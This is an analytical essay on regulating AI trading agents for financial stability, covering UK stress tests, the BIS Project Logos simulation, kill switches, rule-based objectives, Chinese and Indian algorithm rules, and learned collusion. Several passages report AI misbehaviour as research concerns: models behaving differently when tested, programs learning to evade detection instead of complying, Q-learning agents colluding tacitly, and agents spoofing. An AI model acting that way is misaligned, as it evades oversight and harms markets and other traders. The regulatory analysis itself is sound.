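In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed around AI. It accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The committee can only recommend such tests.

The Bank rejected the charge in a letter dated 1 April. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), the Bank was already running scenario analysis and simulations focused on "herding" that could amplify selling during stress. Regulators use "herding" loosely, and the Bank's concern includes monoculture.

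Analysis by the central bank is still a weaker measure than a stress test in which firms must run their own models. The models need to be run together because one firm's sales can trigger sales by the others. Suppose ten firms' programs each sell $0.2bn of shares for every 1% that an index falls, and each $1bn sold lowers the index by 0.3%. A firm that tests its program alone finds a feedback gain of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which turns a 1% shock into a fall of 1.06%. With all ten programs, the gain is 0.6 and the fall is 2.5%. A joint test would reveal this larger fall by collecting every firm's orders after the first shock, calculating the new price, and running each program again at that price.

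The Bank has experience with exercises of this kind, in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn of one another's actions. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that AI makes such exercises more important and should change how central banks run them. AI also makes the results go out of date sooner. A bank's written policy on selling may stay the same for years, but a routine model update can change how an agent trades, and the two versions of Llama in Ouyang and Sui's experiment did trade differently. Breeden raises another problem, that a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

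Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions "continued to appear limited". It also judged that safeguards must keep pace as firms delegate more authority to agents, and that the authorities would need to assess whether system-level safeguards were adequate. It said firms would need to test whether their agents' actions matched the intended objectives, but recognised that actions each firm intends can still combine to destabilise a market.

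This is a judgement about how much firms use agents, and much of the public evidence for it comes from surveys that count firms instead of trades. Better records would help. For agents acting for consumers, the committee wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Existing order records don't show whether the accounts selling in a crash relied on the same model. Regulators could see this if they required the same traceability for trading agents, along with a record of the model's version.

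From 18 March 2027, new reporting requirements will help UK authorities see how much firms depend on important outside suppliers. This should reveal where one failure could disrupt many firms. The information will be less useful for predicting joint selling, because Ross and colleagues found that models from different providers could be as alike as models from the same one. The UK also has a regime for supervising critical suppliers directly, and the Treasury designated five more of them on 17 November 2026. However, the committee thinks the regime would address some risks from advanced AI only partially.

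In Lawfare's *Selling Spirals*, Andrew Lo, who with Amir Khandani reconstructed the hedge-fund losses of August 2007, suggests a monitoring service for markets. The idea comes from an academic rather than a regulator. The service could gather information that no single firm has, such as how many funds hold the same positions. Publishing its warnings would be risky, because a fund that learns its positions are crowded has a reason to sell before the others, and the warning might start the selling it was meant to prevent. Giving the warnings privately to regulators avoids that problem, but someone would still have to decide how to act on them.

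### Project Logos

Central banks are also building a simulated market. On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a research project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language-model agents. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide their money among assets and respond to constraints over time.

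According to a BIS poster, the project will also look for the causes of correlated behaviour, examine amplification under stress and explore ways to shape what agents do. The planned outputs are a proof of concept and a report. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published no results.

The comparison with fixed rules is the most valuable part of the design, because a crash in a market of language-model agents would not by itself show that the models caused it. Kohli's simulated advisers deepened crashes without using a language model. If rule-based managers with the same risk limits sell just as much, the limits are the more likely cause. Researchers could then vary one condition at a time, for instance by giving every agent the same model but different risk limits, or the same limits but different models.

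The project's usefulness depends largely on details that the BIS has not announced, including which models it will use and how trades will move prices. If the agents' orders don't affect prices, researchers could measure how closely the agents' trades are correlated but not how much those trades amplify price moves. Because the project focuses on portfolio managers, it can also provide only limited evidence about when market makers withdraw. Language-model agents that start from a prompt are a poor test of the kind of collusion that Q-learning programs develop.

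### Would a market-wide kill switch help?

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that the simulation work "can also explore mitigants", and one of the questions she listed was "whether guardrails are needed, analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank has not adopted the idea. AGCC, a Scottish business group, cited The Times in reporting that Breeden "has called for a 'kill switch'", which is stronger than what she said in the speech.

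The kill switch is therefore a question for research. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that the measures were under consideration, which was closer to the speech than reports that Breeden demanded them. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's commentary by Berchem, quoted the passage in full but took it as a reference to "the need for kill switches". Breeden did not propose a trigger, say who would operate the switch or define which programs it would stop.

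If the switch stopped everyone's trading, it would resemble the halts exchanges already use, with a different trigger. Stopping only AI programs would be new, and its effect would depend on what those programs were doing. Suppose that for each 1% fall, some investors sell $2bn of shares and others buy $1bn, and that each $1bn of net selling lowers the index by 0.3%. Each 1% fall then causes a further 0.3% fall (a gain of 0.3), so a 1% shock becomes a 1.4% fall. Suppose next that the switch stops the AI programs, and that market depth halves because some of them were market makers.

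| | AI programs do most of the selling | AI programs do most of the buying |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs sell / buy per 1% fall | $1.5bn / $0.2bn | $0.5bn / $0.8bn |
| Other traders sell / buy per 1% fall | $0.5bn / $0.8bn | $1.5bn / $0.2bn |
| Final fall with AI programs | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Final fall without them | 0.8% | 4.5% |

Prices in the two markets look the same until someone uses the switch. The switch reverses part of the shock in one market but more than triples the fall in the other. A regulator would need to know within seconds which kind of market it was dealing with, so it would need live records that show who is selling and which sellers are AI programs.

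Defining an AI program is also difficult. The Dutch trading firms that said 80–100% of their algorithms used machine learning mostly meant linear and logistic regression, according to Hall. They used these simple statistical methods to predict short-term price moves from the order book and recent prices. A switch that covered such methods would stop many ordinary market makers, while one that covered only language-model agents might miss the agents' orders, because an agent can pass its decision to a conventional execution algorithm.

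A switch also does not remove the reason the programs traded alike. If they still hold the same shares and produce the same forecasts when trading resumes, they will sell, unless someone corrects the fault during the pause. Firms that expect the switch to be used might sell beforehand, as investors may do before an ordinary halt. The switch does not protect against collusion, which can reduce the quality of prices for years without causing a crash.

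### Giving agents a public purpose

Breeden also raised the research question of whether agents' objective functions, the scores they are trained or instructed to maximise, "could incorporate public policy objectives". Hall had earlier suggested training a program to follow a written rule book, much as Anthropic trains language models to follow a "constitution". Regulators or exchanges could require the rule book to include their own rules, though Hall thought firms would probably have to adapt these to their own models. Firms would also need to check that a program had learned to comply with the rules and not merely to avoid getting caught breaking them.

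Rules can prohibit a trading program from placing misleading orders, but it is harder to write market stability into the program's objective. One approach is to penalise the program for moving the price, which would discourage heavy selling in a thin market but also discourage useful trades.

The earlier collusion example shows how a penalty on large orders can leave a price further from an asset's value. Each unit bought raises the price by $1, and two competing speculators buy four units each, so the price of an asset worth $112 rises from $100 to $108. Suppose a regulator makes each speculator's program subtract half the square of its order from its profit. If one program buys three units, the other now maximises (9 − q)q − q²/2, where q is its own order, and its best choice is also three. The price stops at $106, where a cartel would have left it, even though the programs have not colluded.

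A penalty that applied only during sharp falls would avoid much of this damage. But firms have little reason to adopt one voluntarily, because an agent that holds back while its rivals sell gets a worse price. Regulators would have to make the penalty compulsory, and then every agent would contain the same formula. If the formula were wrong about which falls were dangerous, all the agents would share the error.

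### Rules that cover every algorithm

Two large markets already have binding rules on trading programs, which apply whether or not a program uses AI. The Chinese securities regulator's rules took effect in October 2024. Traders must report their accounts, funds, strategies and software before they start program trading. Accounts that send at least 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or 20,000 in a day, count as high-frequency. They must report additional information and may be charged higher fees.

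In February 2024, before those rules took effect, China's exchanges barred the quantitative fund manager Lingjun from trading for three days after its programs sold about 2.57bn yuan of shares within a minute of the opening. This approach acts directly on amplification, because it discourages large, fast sales whatever produced them. However, a fund with a good reason to sell quickly may also hesitate, which makes prices slower to reflect bad news.

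Speed thresholds would miss the crash that Wang and Saxena simulated. Their 400 agents each made one decision every four minutes, so together they averaged fewer than two orders a second, and no single account came near the threshold of 300.

India's rules are better suited to that problem. Its securities regulator published a framework for retail algorithms in February 2025 and phased it in from that October. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer, and providers must register as research analysts if users cannot see their algorithms' logic. Orders from registered algorithms must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, and exchanges must be able to stop all orders from a particular algorithm. If 50,000 customers of different brokers use one algorithm, the exchange can add up their orders and halt them together, which no single broker could do.

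Two algorithms with different identifiers may query the same language model, and investors who write their own slower programs don't have to register them. Labelling the underlying model would help, though firms change models often and may combine several in one decision. Neither identifiers nor labels would detect collusion between two firms whose programs learned separately.

The main US proposal on predictive technology, made by the SEC in July 2023, would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology they use with investors. It would have covered, for example, an app that learned to encourage frequent trading because frequent trading earned the broker more. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The withdrawal removed little protection against investors all selling at once, because even under the rule, an adviser with no conflict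 of interest could have given a million clients the same mistaken advice to sell.

Slowing the market itself is another way to cover every program. In *Selling Spirals*, Albert Kyle, who helped study the 2010 crash account by account, suggests slower trading. In earlier academic work, he and Jeongmin Lee proposed an exchange on which each order has a maximum speed. With a limit of 20 shares a second, a sale of 2,000 shares would take at least 100 seconds, long enough for new bids to arrive. Slower orders would probably have helped in 2010, but they do not reduce correlation, and in Zhao's simulation of the Korean funds, spreading out predictable trades made prices more volatile. Anyone who needs to sell would also bear the risk of a price change for longer.

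### The case for technology-neutral rules

Past flash crashes support rules that apply to all trading programs, however they make decisions. Simple fixed instructions contributed to the 2010 crash and drove the Korean funds' trades. If order limits applied only to AI, firms could avoid them by using simpler programs that are just as dangerous, or by describing their models differently. Rules that cover every program also don't need rewriting each time a new kind of model appears.

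Rules that apply only to AI could even lead more firms to trade alike. If each trading model needed a costly approval, small firms might stop building their own and rent an approved one from a large supplier. That model might be less likely to fail, but any failure would affect more firms at once. Strict rules might also discourage firms from using programs that find pricing errors or buy in months of market stress, as some AI-driven funds did in the Hong Kong study.

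Neutrality is less convincing for rules on testing and oversight, because many of these assume that a program will keep behaving as it did when tested. Breeden said that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a human in the loop for all their actions is unlikely to be realistic. Regulators could sensibly keep limits on orders, positions and losses the same for every trader, but require extra safeguards where a program's behaviour can change without anyone rewriting its code. These could include repeating tests after each model update, saving copies of the version in use, and recording the information it received.

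### Why learned collusion is hard to prosecute

Under US and EU competition law, collusion generally requires some form of agreement or coordination between firms. A firm that independently decides to match a rival's prices has normally broken no law. The Q-learning speculators in Dou and colleagues' experiment learned to trade less aggressively using only a public price and their own profits, so an investigator would find no meeting, email or shared instruction.

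Software can still provide evidence of an agreement. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data and that it used each landlord's data to set the others' rents. That case involved a common supplier and a flow of confidential information, both of which might be absent when two trading firms' programs learn separately on a public exchange.

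Regulators can also use market-abuse law, but it suits some strategies better than others. US law defines spoofing partly by the trader's intent to cancel an order, which is hard to apply to a learning program. European and UK rules allow civil penalties without proof of intent if orders give a false signal or create an artificial price. They specifically cover algorithmic orders that give a false signal by starting or exacerbating a trend. A program that buys to attract trend followers might be covered. The colluding speculators are a harder case, because their orders are genuine and push the price towards its true value. The orders are smaller than they would be under competition, but trading less is not normally manipulation.

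The FCA has begun to consider these gaps in its 2026 horizon scan, a survey of possible future risks. According to A-Team Insight, the FCA warns that interacting AI agents could collude or spoof without anyone directing each step. Existing surveillance relies on identifying people, communications and intent. The scan describes scenarios and does not change the law.

A regulator with saved copies of two firms' programs could test them for collusion away from the market by repeating Dou and colleagues' experiments, making one program trade too much or hiding the last price from both. It could not detect every case this way, because the programs in those experiments that colluded through biased learning did not punish each other.

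Even with proof that programs punish each other, regulators would still have to decide who is liable. A firm might have chosen a learning rate because it made the program reliable, without knowing that it would also raise profits at other traders' expense. Making firms liable for the result alone would give them a strong reason to test for collusion, but the authorities would need to know what profits would have been under competition. Researchers can calculate that figure in a simulation, but in a real market high profits may also come from better forecasts, and penalising them would discourage the research that makes prices more accurate.
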